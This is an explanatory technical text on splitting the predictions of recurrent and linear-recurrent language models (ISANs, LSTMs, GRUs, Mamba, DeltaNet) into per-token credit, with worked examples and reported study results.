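An opening bracket moves the 1 up one place, unless it is already at the top, and a closing bracket moves it down, unless it is at the bottom. All other characters leave the state unchanged. These rules are enough to predict the network's output for any text. But no token has an offset, so every contribution is zero and the start state gets all the credit.

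If the start state is the reference, the opening bracket has an offset of (−1, 1, 0). The closing bracket still has none, because at depth 0 it leaves the state unchanged. It therefore gets no credit in any text, although closing brackets are half of the task. After "((", the first bracket contributes (0, −1, 1) and the second contributes (−1, 1, 0). The first gets all the credit for depth 2, but the network needed both to reach that depth.

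A different network could solve much the same task by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. Its contributions would explain the depth perfectly. Whether the sum explains a prediction therefore depends on both the task and how the network does it.

Foerster and colleagues could only partly describe the matrices in the network trained on Wikipedia text. They measured how much each matrix stretches the hidden state in different directions. Each letter's matrix stretches one direction much more than the rest, while the matrix for the space has no such direction. The letters' directions also line up well with the one the readout uses to predict a space. In the example they plot, for the letter "a", the state's position along this direction correlates with the log probability that a space comes next. So each letter's matrix acts most strongly on the part of the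 state that bears on whether the word is about to end, which a list of contributions to one prediction would not show.

### What the sum is a record of

A defender of the contributions can say that they correctly answer a narrower question, which is where each part of a logit entered the hidden state. Tracing a bank balance back to its deposits is similar. If someone deposits $100 and interest turns it into $300, all $300 come from that deposit. This is correct and useful for deciding whose money it is, but it doesn't show who set the interest rate.

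The split gives exactly the logits that the network would have produced if it had left out one token's offset and kept every matrix. With the start state as the reference, it also shows exactly what would change if the text had started later, as with "_annual". It can help a researcher find where the network stores something, as with the space. But someone who wants to know which word to edit, or which letters distinguish "revenue" from "reverse", has to take the matrices into account.

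### Giving credit to pairs

The trouble with "not good" is that −2 belongs to neither word alone, so one remedy is to give it to the pair. In an ISAN, this can be done exactly. Deleting a token is the same as setting its offset to zero and replacing its matrix with the identity matrix $I$. Let $D_x = W_x - I$, which is what the matrix does beyond leaving the state alone. With a start state of zero, the logits after reading $x$ and then $y$ are

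$$b_{ro} + W_{ro}\,b_x + W_{ro}\,b_y + W_{ro}\,D_y\,b_x.$$

After the intercepts, the next two terms are what each token adds when it is the whole text. The last term appears only when both tokens are present, so it is credited to the pair. In either order, "not good" or "good not", "good" gets 1, "not" gets 0 and the pair gets −2, as a reader would expect.

The pair's −2 also explains why the two exact splits disagree. Contributions give it to the earlier word, while changes in the score give it to the later one. The Shapley value, applied to deletions, gives half to each, so "not" gets −1 and "good" gets 0. All of these terms come from the network's scores for the full text and its shortened versions, so moving the zero of the hidden state doesn't affect them.

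Longer texts also have terms for groups of three or more tokens. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and more than a million groups in all, so the method is practical only if the larger groups add little. That seems unlikely for the space and the letters of "reve", since it may take all of them to identify the word.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, calculate a similar term for LSTMs, using a method that scores any phrase within a sentence. For a phrase with a negation, they take the score of the whole phrase and subtract the scores of the negating word and of the words it negates. In film-review phrases of fewer than ten words, this difference clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". When they calculated the same difference by replacing words with zeros, the two groups overlapped around zero.

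Their phrase scores come from multiplying out the product of gate and content. Some of the terms combine one word's effect on the gate with another word's effect on the content, so a word that only affects a gate can now appear in the explanation. The user still has to decide which of these cross-terms to credit to the phrase. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), which generalizes the method, counts 15 of them from the forget and input gates and lets the user choose which to include.

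There is evidence that pairs of words account for much of how a network judges reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied a GRU trained to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020). The network keeps a running score as a position along a line in its hidden state. Words such as "good" and "bad" move the state along this line, while "not" and "extremely" push it off the line, which changes the effect of the words that follow. The state then drifts back to the line. Most of the displacement lies in two directions and fades along them with average timescales of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

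The researchers plot how a modifier changes the effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words that might come next. Each line in this plot, which they call a barcode, is roughly the term for the modifier paired with one of those words. The barcode for "the" is close to zero everywhere. "Extremely" strengthens both kinds of word, and "not" makes positive words more negative and negative words more positive. When the researchers removed the displacement at every step, the network stopped responding to modifiers but still added up the other words.

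The learned start state also acts like "extremely", giving extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing this effect reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by 68, or 0.17% of the reviews. If a split gave the start state its own term, that term would leave out this effect, which appears in the credit of the first few words.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added pair terms to a bag-of-words model. Besides its fixed weight, each word now has extra weights that switch on after a modifier and fade with distance, and the beginning and end of a review count as modifiers too. These are the percentages of reviews that each model labels correctly:

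| | Yelp | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| bag of words with modifiers | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

The modifiers close about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the best network on Yelp, the GRU, and about 60% of the gap to the best network on the film reviews, the LSTM. Both tasks are easy cases for pairs, since fixed weights for single words already label about nine reviews in ten correctly. Single inputs achieve far less in next-letter prediction, so much more depends on combinations.

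## How is credit assigned when the network is not linear, as in an LSTM?

An LSTM's gates depend on all the earlier words, as a RAN's do. An exact split is harder in an LSTM because earlier words also affect what each new word writes to the memory, and the memory passes through a tanh before it reaches the output. Several methods split the logits anyway, and most of them start from the fact that the memory is updated by addition.

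### What an LSTM stores

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a memory cell $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$. When it reads a token with vector $x_t$, it computes three gates, $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$, and then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(b_c + U_c\,h_{t-1} + V_c\,x_t) \\
c_t &= f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde c_t \\
h_t &= o_t \circ \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

Each gate has the same form as in a RAN, $\sigma(b + U h_{t-1} + V x_t)$, with its own intercepts $b$ and matrices $U$ and $V$. The input gate $i_t$ and the forget gate $f_t$ work as they do in a RAN, but the new content $\tilde c_t$ that the input gate scales now depends on the old hidden state as well as the newest token. The LSTM also has an output gate $o_t$, which a RAN lacks, to set how much of the memory, after a tanh, reaches the hidden state.

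Levy and colleagues follow the memory cell back to the start of the text and get

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_j^t \circ \tilde c_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \circ f_{j+1} \circ \cdots \circ f_t.$$

This has the same form as a RAN's weighted sum, but with the content $\tilde c_j$ in place of the token's vector. In "river bank", the network computes the content for "bank" from a hidden state that already reflects "river". If we credit the whole term to "bank", we also credit "bank" with what "river" contributed.

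To find out how much this dependence helps, Levy and colleagues trained networks with parts of the LSTM missing, using settings that other researchers had tuned for the full LSTM. For question answering and translation, higher scores are better:

| | perplexity, Penn Treebank (large) | question answering | translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.8 | 77.5 | 38.2 |
| content computed from the newest token only | 76.0 | 78.2 | 37.8 |
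| the same, with no output gate | 78.5 | 77.2 | 38.4 |
| no gates and no memory cell | 126.1 | 73.3 | 26.5 |

Networks whose content doesn't depend on the earlier words perform about as well as LSTMs, while networks without a memory cell perform much worse. This suggests that the weighted sum accounts for most of an LSTM's performance. A standard LSTM may still use the other connections, though, since a network can come to rely on connections it could have done without.

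### Following each word through the memory

Consider a small LSTM that reads "great but dull" and judges whether a review is positive. Its memory cell has one entry. "Great" writes 0.8. "But" writes nothing and sets the forget gate to 0.25. "Dull" keeps the old memory and writes −0.6. The memory therefore goes from 0.8 to 0.2 to −0.4. If the last output gate is 1 and the readout multiplies by 10, the logit of "positive" is 10 × tanh(−0.4), or −3.80. (Real gates only come close to 1, but rounding keeps the arithmetic simple.)

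The first split comes from Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. It credits each word with the change in the squeezed memory when the network reads it. If $W_y$ is the readout's row for class $y$ and $T$ is the last step, then

$$W_y h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} W_y \bigl( o_T \circ (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}) \bigr).$$

As with the running score in "not good", the changes add up to the total. In the example, "great" changes the score by 6.64, "but" by −4.67 and "dull" by −5.77. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product, so each word multiplies the exponentiated score of the class by one factor, and a factor of 1 means no effect.

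Murdoch and Szlam found that this version gave high scores to many irrelevant words, because it takes no account of what later forget gates do to a word's content. "Great" keeps its full 6.64 although three-quarters of what it wrote is gone by the end. Their second version starts from what is left of each word's content at the end of the text,

$$e_{j} = f_T \circ \cdots \circ f_{j+1} \circ i_j \circ \tilde c_j,$$

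and adds these remainders one at a time. The credit of word $j$ is

$$W_y \bigl( o_T \circ [\tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_{j-1})] \bigr).$$

The remainders in the example are 0.2, 0 and −0.6, so "great" gets 1.97, "but" gets 0 and "dull" again gets −5.77. Both versions add up to −3.80. They give "but" different scores because only the first version credits a word with its effect on the existing memory. Two exact splits of "good not" differed on "not" for the same reason.

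The second version also depends on the order in which we add the remainders. If we added "dull" first, it would get −5.37 and "great" would get 1.57. Murdoch and Szlam add them in the order of the text, which is natural, but once the memory is written as a sum, its terms can be added in any order.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, work with the hidden state directly. They suppose that the network keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of each entry and adds something new, so a word's credit is

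$$W_y \bigl[ (h_t - \alpha_t \circ h_{t-1}) \circ \alpha_{t+1} \circ \cdots \circ \alpha_T \bigr].$$

In a GRU, which has no separate memory cell, $\alpha_t$ is simply one of the gates. The LSTM's tanh means that no such fraction exists, so Du and colleagues approximate it by $f_t \circ o_t / o_{t-1}$. The three splits of "great but dull" are:

| | "great" | "but" | "dull" | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
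| change in the squeezed memory | 6.64 | −4.67 | −5.77 | −3.80 |
| remainders, in the order of the text | 1.97 | 0 | −5.77 | −3.80 |
| hidden state with a kept fraction | 1.66 | 0.31 | −5.77 | −3.80 |

"But" gets 0.31 in the last row only because of the approximation. The total is still exact, as it would be for any $\alpha_t$, because each term subtracts what the previous one added. An exact total is therefore not evidence that the fractions are right. For example, setting every $\alpha_t$ to 1 credits each word with the change in the hidden state, and setting every $\alpha_t$ to 0 gives the last word all the credit.

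### Phrase rules and deleted clauses

Murdoch and Szlam tested their scores by using them to build a rule-based classifier. They looked for phrases in which every word had a factor above 1.1 for the same class. For each class, they averaged the product of a phrase's factors over all its occurrences, then ranked the phrases by the ratio of the two classes' averages. The classifier goes down this list until it finds a phrase that occurs in the text and returns that phrase's class.

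The rules look sensible. Phrases such as "hidden gem" and "highly recommended" mark a positive Yelp review, and "not worth the money" marks a negative one. For a third task, answering questions about films from Wikipedia articles, a rule can contain a slot for a name, as in "written by" followed by a name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Yelp reviews | film reviews | film questions |
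|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| rules from the remainders | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| rules from changes in the squeezed memory | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

A list of phrases thus recovers much of the LSTM's accuracy. Accounting for later forget gates helps on two of the three tasks but makes little difference on the film reviews, which are single sentences. The rules fail where context reverses a phrase's usual meaning. "Is a great" counts as positive, but one reviewer uses it to say that a great subject was wasted. "Mess" counts as negative, but another reviewer calls a film a gorgeous, breathtaking mess. The LSTM classified both reviews correctly. Because the rules use averages over many texts, their accuracy shows that the scores identify phrases that usually matter, but not whether a word's score in a particular sentence is correct.

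To test how credit is split for single predictions, Du and colleagues took 142 film reviews with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part each method gave more credit, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. With their method, it fell by 0.32 on average for an LSTM and 0.31 for a GRU. With the plain change in the hidden state, which ignores forgetting, it fell by 0.21 for both. Multiplying each input by its gradient did almost as well as their method for the GRU, at 0.30.

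Du and colleagues also used the split to trace a mistake. One review called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic", and the LSTM classified it as negative with 99.97% confidence. Most of the credit for that prediction went to "terribly". They checked the word's scores across the data and found that it consistently pushed predictions toward negative, much like "terrible". The LSTM had seen few examples of "terribly" in training and had apparently not learned that it can also mean "extremely". The split therefore probably reflects how the network made its prediction, even though a person would not read the sentence that way.

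### Separating a phrase from everything else

The splits so far have to give every joint effect to one word or another. The method that Murdoch and colleagues used to study negation, called contextual decomposition, doesn't. A user chooses a phrase, and the method divides the hidden state at every step into two parts,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

where $\beta_t$ is supposed to come from the phrase alone. Everything else goes into $\gamma_t$, including the joint effects of the phrase and other words. The memory cell gets a similar division. The phrase's score is the readout times $\beta_T$, which we can compare with a coefficient in logistic regression.

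At each step, the method first has to divide the gates and the new content. Before $\sigma$ or tanh, each of these is a sum of three parts: one from the phrase, one from the rest of the text and an intercept. Afterward it is no longer a sum, so the method calculates how much each part changes the result when it is added, and averages over the orders in which the parts could be added. For two parts $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the function tanh, the share of $y_1$ is

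$$\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr].$$

This is the Shapley value again, applied to a single nonlinear function inside the network instead of the whole prediction. It removes the dependence on order that the remainders had. Murdoch and colleagues made one exception, always putting the intercept first because this improved their results.

Next, the method multiplies out the products in the memory update. The input gate and the new content have three parts each, which makes nine products. The forget gate has three parts and the old memory has two, which makes six more. The method credits the phrase with the five products that combine it with itself or with an intercept, and assigns the other ten to the rest. Finally, it splits the tanh of the memory using the same averaging and multiplies both shares by the whole output gate.

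In "great but dull", suppose the intercept sets the forget gate to 1 and "but" lowers it by 0.75. The 0.8 that "great" wrote to memory splits into 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is credited to "great", and 0.8 × (−0.75) = −0.6, which is a joint effect of "great" and "but". The memory of −0.4 consists of 0.8 from "great" and −1.2 from everything else. Averaging over the two orders gives "great" a score of 5.59. The same calculation gives "dull" −5.57 and "but" 0. The three scores sum to almost 0, and the remaining −3.82 is a joint effect, mostly of "but" making the network discount "great".

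A reader would explain the verdict in much the same way. Murdoch and colleagues report a similar real example, "used to be my favorite". Their method scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four earlier methods score "favorite" as neutral or negative. Across film reviews, their method's scores for single words also have a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a logistic regression. But a word's coefficient is the same in every sentence, so a method can increase this correlation by ignoring context.

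The phrase's part also depends on the words around it, because the averaging formula contains those words' part, as Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. If the rest of the text had left 2 in the memory instead of −1.2, "great" would score 3.46 instead of 5.59, even though it wrote the same thing to the memory. The output gate, which depends on the whole text, also multiplies the phrase's share. Jin and colleagues instead average over many possible surroundings, which they sample from a language model. They also tried giving an LSTM the phrase without any surroundings. On film reviews, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings of phrases, against 0.47 for contextual decomposition.

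In *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) found that the two parts add up to a language model's logits with an error of less than a hundred-thousandth of the logits' size. They warn that this figure does not measure a second kind of error, which is putting too much or too little into the phrase's part. They then measured the joint effect of two words as the difference between the part for both words together and the sum of the parts for each. For words a given distance apart in the text, this difference tends to shrink as their grammatical connection becomes more remote. The joint effects therefore follow the structure of the sentence to some extent, which would be unlikely if they were just an accident of the arithmetic. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) later extended the method to transformers and used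 it to find which internal components matter for a task.

### Singular verbs and masculine pronouns

*Analysing Neural Language Models*, by Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, is the most detailed use of the method on next-token prediction. It studies an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units each, to find which earlier words lead it to predict a singular or plural verb. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb has to agree with "boys", not with the closer noun "car".

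They changed the list of products that count as the phrase's own. A product now counts when other words affect a gate that acts on the phrase's content, because the words in between help determine when the subject's number should affect the prediction. It still doesn't count when the phrase affects a gate that acts on other words' content. This follows Arras and colleagues' rule of giving all the credit to the content and none to the gate. The product of two intercepts also counts, but only at steps where the network is reading the phrase.

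The researchers then computed the logits of the singular and plural verb from the subject's part alone, and from the part that comes from the intercepts and the start state. The table shows how often the correct verb had the higher logit, in percent:

| subject | noun in between | whole network | subject's part | intercepts' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 |
| plural | none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 |
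| singular | singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| singular | plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| plural | singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| plural | plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The intercepts nearly always favor the singular verb. A plural subject's part is enough to produce the plural verb every time, while a singular subject's part sometimes fails to produce the singular. The researchers conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural verb only when given evidence for one, which they call default reasoning.

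The subject's contribution alone can predict the verb form more accurately than the whole network. When a singular name stood between a plural subject and its verb, the network chose the right verb form in only 68.9% of sentences, but the subject's contribution favored it in 98.3%. The memory apparently still held the information that the subject was plural, but other contributions outweighed it.

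Pronouns gave a similar result. The researchers compared the logits of "he" and "she" after phrases like "The father likes the woman, because", using 500 for each combination of genders. The intercepts' contribution favored "he" every time, even when both people were women. The whole network favored "he" in only 1.2% of the cases with two women, so the two female nouns together nearly always outweighed the intercepts' contribution. When both people were instead described by stereotypically female job titles, the network still favored "he" in 84.6% of cases.

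A default doesn't have to be the more common form. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, but the plural verbs in the agreement test were more than five times as frequent as the singular ones.

### How much of the default is in the method?

Singular subjects do worse partly because the figures above include the intercepts that the readout adds to the logits. These intercepts reflect how common each word is, so they favor the plural verbs. Without them, the singular subject's part favors the correct verb in 91.3% of the simplest sentences instead of 73.3%, and in more than 99% of sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb.

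The readout's intercepts have an even larger effect on pronouns. The intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a difference that multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5. In sentences about two women, the subject's part favors "he" 77.2% of the time with these intercepts and 0.8% without them. So masculine and feminine nouns do each favor the matching pronoun, but the intercepts usually outweigh the contribution of a feminine subject.

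The order of the parts matters too. The researchers had at first put the intercepts first in every ordering, as Murdoch and colleagues did. After the paper had been reviewed, they found that this gives the intercepts a larger share, and they recalculated everything with all the orderings. They report both sets of numbers and say that the conclusions are the same. The difference is largest when they take the subject's part and leave out every product that involves an intercept. These are again the percentages of correct verbs:

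| subject | noun in between | intercepts first | all orderings | all orderings, without the readout's intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | none | 7.7 | 69.7 | 86.3 |
| plural | none | 65.7 | 100 | 100 |
| singular | singular | 14.8 | 72.7 | 88.7 |
| singular | plural | 14.3 | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| plural | singular | 82.7 | 100 | 100 |
| plural | plural | 81.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Singular verbs depend more on the intercepts than plural verbs do in every column, so that conclusion holds, but the strength of the effect differs between columns. With a singular subject and no intercepts, the network prefers the wrong verb about nine times in ten in the first column and the right verb more than eight times in ten in the last. The paper describes the network without its intercepts as strongly preferring plural verbs, which fits the first column much better than the other two.

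The predictions also don't determine what belongs to an intercept and what belongs to a word, and no choice of ordering can solve this problem. Suppose one entry of each word's vector records number, with −1 for singular nouns, 1 for plural nouns and 0 for words without number, and suppose the relevant intercept is 0. Singular and plural then appear to contribute equally, in opposite directions. If we add 1 to that entry for every word and lower the intercept to compensate, singular nouns have 0, plural nouns have 2, and the lower intercept shifts the result toward the singular. Every gate and prediction is the same as before, but singular now looks like a default stored in the intercept.

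This follows from the LSTM's equations and applies to the first layer's intercepts. The zero point of an ISAN's hidden state is arbitrary in the same way. The shift also moves words without number from 0 to 1, so the total for such a word and the intercept doesn't change. A default that doesn't depend on the shift would have to appear in that total. The study offers some evidence that it does, since words without number also contributed strongly to singular verbs. A more direct check would be to see which verb the network gives a higher probability when no word in the text has a number, which requires no split.

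### When position is stored as size

All these methods can attach a piece of the hidden state or memory to each word. But *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small GRUs whose hidden state has no separate direction for each earlier input, so we can't use one to read or erase the second word without touching the third.

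Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Networks with 512 or 1,024 entries in the hidden state learned to store the token at each position in its own set of directions. When the researchers swapped those parts of the hidden state between two sequences, the networks with 1,024 entries produced the expected mixture of tokens essentially every time, and those with 512 did so 91% of the time. The same swap almost never worked in networks with 48 or 64 entries, although these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

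The small networks encode a token's position in the scale of its vector. Their gates close gradually as they read, so each token is added to the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose there are two tokens, "a" with the direction (1, 0) and "b" with the direction (0, 1), and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a b a" is then stored as (1.01, 0.1). The first entry is the largest, so the network outputs "a". It then receives that "a" as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the entry for "b" is the largest. Subtracting (0, 0.1) after outputting "b" leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final "a". Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

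A token has the same direction in every position, but its scale depends on the position. To change the second token, we subtract the old token's direction from the new one's, multiply the result by the scale for the second position, and add it to the state. With scales learned for each position, this produced the right sequence 87% of the time in networks with 64 entries. Simpler ways of reading the state, a linear readout and a small neural network, could not recover the whole sequence at once, because the larger contributions of earlier tokens obscure each token's own.

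A split like that of Du and colleagues could still track what each token wrote to the hidden state and how much of it remained, but the size of a token's piece would no longer indicate how much the token matters. In the toy version, the last token's piece is a hundredth the size of the first one's, even though both tokens are equally necessary for repeating the sequence. Ranking the tokens by the size of their pieces would therefore rank them by position.

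*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists this result as a counterexample to the idea that networks represent every feature as a direction. Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether onion representations are useful in models trained on more complex, real-world tasks, because they suit reading a sequence back in order and not looking up an arbitrary item. In their experiments, changing a token at its scale also worked about 95% of the time in the largest networks, which have separate directions for each position, so the method's success alone doesn't show that a network stores positions by size. The evidence for the small networks is that this method worked where exchanging directions failed.

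## Can today's recurrent language models be read this way?

The recurrent layers in many current language models have no tanh between one state and the next, and they compute their gates and matrices only from the input at the current position. Each layer's state is therefore a sum over earlier positions, as in an ISAN. But a language model stacks dozens of layers with other operations in between, so the exact sum holds only within a single layer.

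### Layers that store and erase

Most of these layers work as a memory for associations. At each position $t$, the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from its input. The key determines where in the memory the layer stores the value, and the query determines what it reads back. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write the simplest version, called linear attention, as

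$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t,$$

where the matrix $S_t$ is the memory and $o_t$ is the layer's output. Nothing ever leaves this memory, so old associations interfere with new ones. Later designs keep the same form but multiply the old memory by a transition matrix $M_t$ first:

| layer | transition matrix $M_t$ | what the position adds |
|---|---|---|
| linear attention | $I$ | $k_t v_t^\top$ |
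| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t I$ | $k_t v_t^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ | $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) D_t$ | $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ |

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole memory. The diagonal matrix $D_t$ does the same at a separate rate for each entry of the key. The number $\beta_t$ controls replacement. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t$ is 1, the layer erases whatever it had stored under that key before adding the new value.

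Following each value forward through the later matrices gives the sum for all five layers:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad w_{t,s} = \beta_s\; q_t^\top M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{s+1} k_s,$$

with $\beta_s = 1$ for the layers that don't have it. Each weight is a single number, so a position's contribution to the layer's output is its value times that number. The original Mamba layer runs a small recurrence for each entry of its input, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ with output $y_t = C_t h_t$, and its sum is

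$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j\, x_j.$$

Both sums are exact if we hold the coefficients fixed at the values the layer computed on this text. The RAN's split is exact under the same condition.

Even then, a DeltaNet layer allows more than one exact split. Suppose a text states the same fact twice. Both times, the layer stores the value 3 under the same key of length 1, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal to 1. At the second mention, the matrix erases the first value, so the formula gives the first mention 0 and the second mention 3. But we can also write the update of Gated DeltaNet as a correction:

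$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \bigl(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t\bigr)^\top.$$

If we credit each position with the correction it makes, the first mention gets 3 and the second gets 0, because the memory already held the right value by then. Both splits add up to 3, and deleting either mention alone would leave the output at 3.

### Which models use them

Most prominent released models with such layers are hybrids, which also contain some softmax-attention layers. A softmax-attention layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions. It compares the current query with every key, turns the matches into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Keeping every key and value makes exact lookup easier, but the storage needed grows with the text, so hybrids use softmax attention sparingly.

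*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Granite-4.0-H, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear among the released hybrids. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax-attention layer, while the Granite models in that study have 36 Mamba-2 layers and four softmax-attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) describes the model of that name, which has 48 billion parameters and uses Kimi Delta Attention. It needs up to 75% less storage for keys and values than a comparable model with softmax attention throughout.

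The design was still in use in late 2026. In July, Dborin wrote in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* (2026) that the latest Qwen and Kimi families used two variants of DeltaNet. On November 30, the research institute Ai2 released five small hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters (*Introducing Olmicro*). Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) lists them under Gated DeltaNet.

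### Where the exact sum ends

We want credit for a logit, not for the output of one layer. In a Mamba model, several operations lie between the two.

Before the recurrence, a short convolution replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mix of that vector and the few before it, so the term for "dog" in the layer's sum also contains some of "hot". We could still separate the two after this mixing, but the model then applies SiLU, which multiplies a number $x$ by $\sigma(x)$. If "hot" and "dog" each add 1 to an entry, SiLU turns the total of 2 into 1.76. Either word alone would give 0.73, so the remaining 0.30 comes from the two together.

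After the recurrence, the model multiplies the output by a gate computed from the current position. Normalization then divides a vector by its size, so each part of the vector depends on all the others. If one token contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 4), the vector has length 5 and the first token's 3 becomes 0.6, whereas it would become 1 without the second token.

Stacking layers causes the largest problem. In the second layer, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from "not", which the first layer added. The second layer's sum is exact, but each term corresponds to a position whose vector mixes information from its own token and earlier ones. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers, so by the last one a term labeled "good" can contain information from every earlier word.

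*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for a video model built on Mamba. Its split of the state is exact, but the step from the state to the logit is only a first-order approximation, which treats the later layers as if they responded in proportion to small changes.

### Freezing the whole network

One way to still get an exact sum for the logits is to freeze every coefficient in the network, not just those of the recurrence. Two studies have done this for transformers, where the main coefficients are the attention weights.

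Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs a model on a text and holds three things constant: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalization, and one factor of each nonlinear function. For SiLU, for example, $\sigma(x)$ becomes a fixed number. What remains is linear, so the final vector, from which the model computes its logits, is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

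$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and each $J_i$ depends on the entire text. Golden tested this on models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. At ordinary numerical precision, the sum reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, also fix the attention weights and divisors, but replace each curve with its tangent line at the actual input. The tangent line usually doesn't pass through the origin, so their logits include a constant term that isn't assigned to any token.

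The "hot dog" example shows how the two methods differ. Two words each add 1 before SiLU, and the result is 1.76:

| | each word gets | constant | total | predicted result with one word | actual result with one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| freeze $\sigma(x)$ | 0.88 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| tangent line | 1.09 | −0.42 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Both splits are exact for the text with two words but wrong for the text with one. Freezing turns the network's response to this input into a constant. The sum must be exact here because the constants came from this run. The network would compute other constants on another input, and the frozen sum contains no information about them. Golden states that the match holds only at the original input, not even for nearby inputs.

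As with the LSTM splits, an exact total is no evidence that the credit is right, because it doesn't show which factor of a product we should have frozen.

Oh and Schuler used their split to measure each token's effect on the prediction. They subtracted the token's term from the logits, recomputed the softmax, and measured how far the log probability of the next word fell. In a transformer with about 125 million parameters, the tokens with the largest effects were mainly words that often occur together with the next word. Words linked to it by grammar or by reference to the same person or thing came next. This fits what readers would expect, but some tokens had negative effects and no easily interpretable relationship to the predicted word.

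### Credit through a Mamba model

The earliest method for Mamba uses the weights in the layer's sum. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, point out that $C_t A_t \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$ acts as an attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$. To combine the layers, they average these weights over all entries of a layer's input, add an identity matrix for the connection that bypasses the layer, and multiply the resulting matrices together. A variant also uses gradients, so the result depends on which output we want to explain. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the approach to two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin.

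This has the same weakness as the RAN's arrows, since a weight gives no information about the vector it multiplies. Mamba's weights can also be negative, unlike those of softmax attention, so averaging can cancel large effects. The plots in the later paper show absolute values, which omit the sign.

*MambaLRP* passes credit backward from the output instead. Its starting point is to multiply each input by its gradient, which in a Mamba model produces credits that don't add up to the output. Three changes repair most of this:

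1. In SiLU, hold $\sigma(x)$ constant.
2. In the recurrence, hold $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant.
3. At the gate, halve the credit of both factors.

The last change is necessary because multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results counts a product twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, each contributes 6, for a total of 12, but the product is 6. After the changes, the credits add up to the output except for the part that comes from intercepts.

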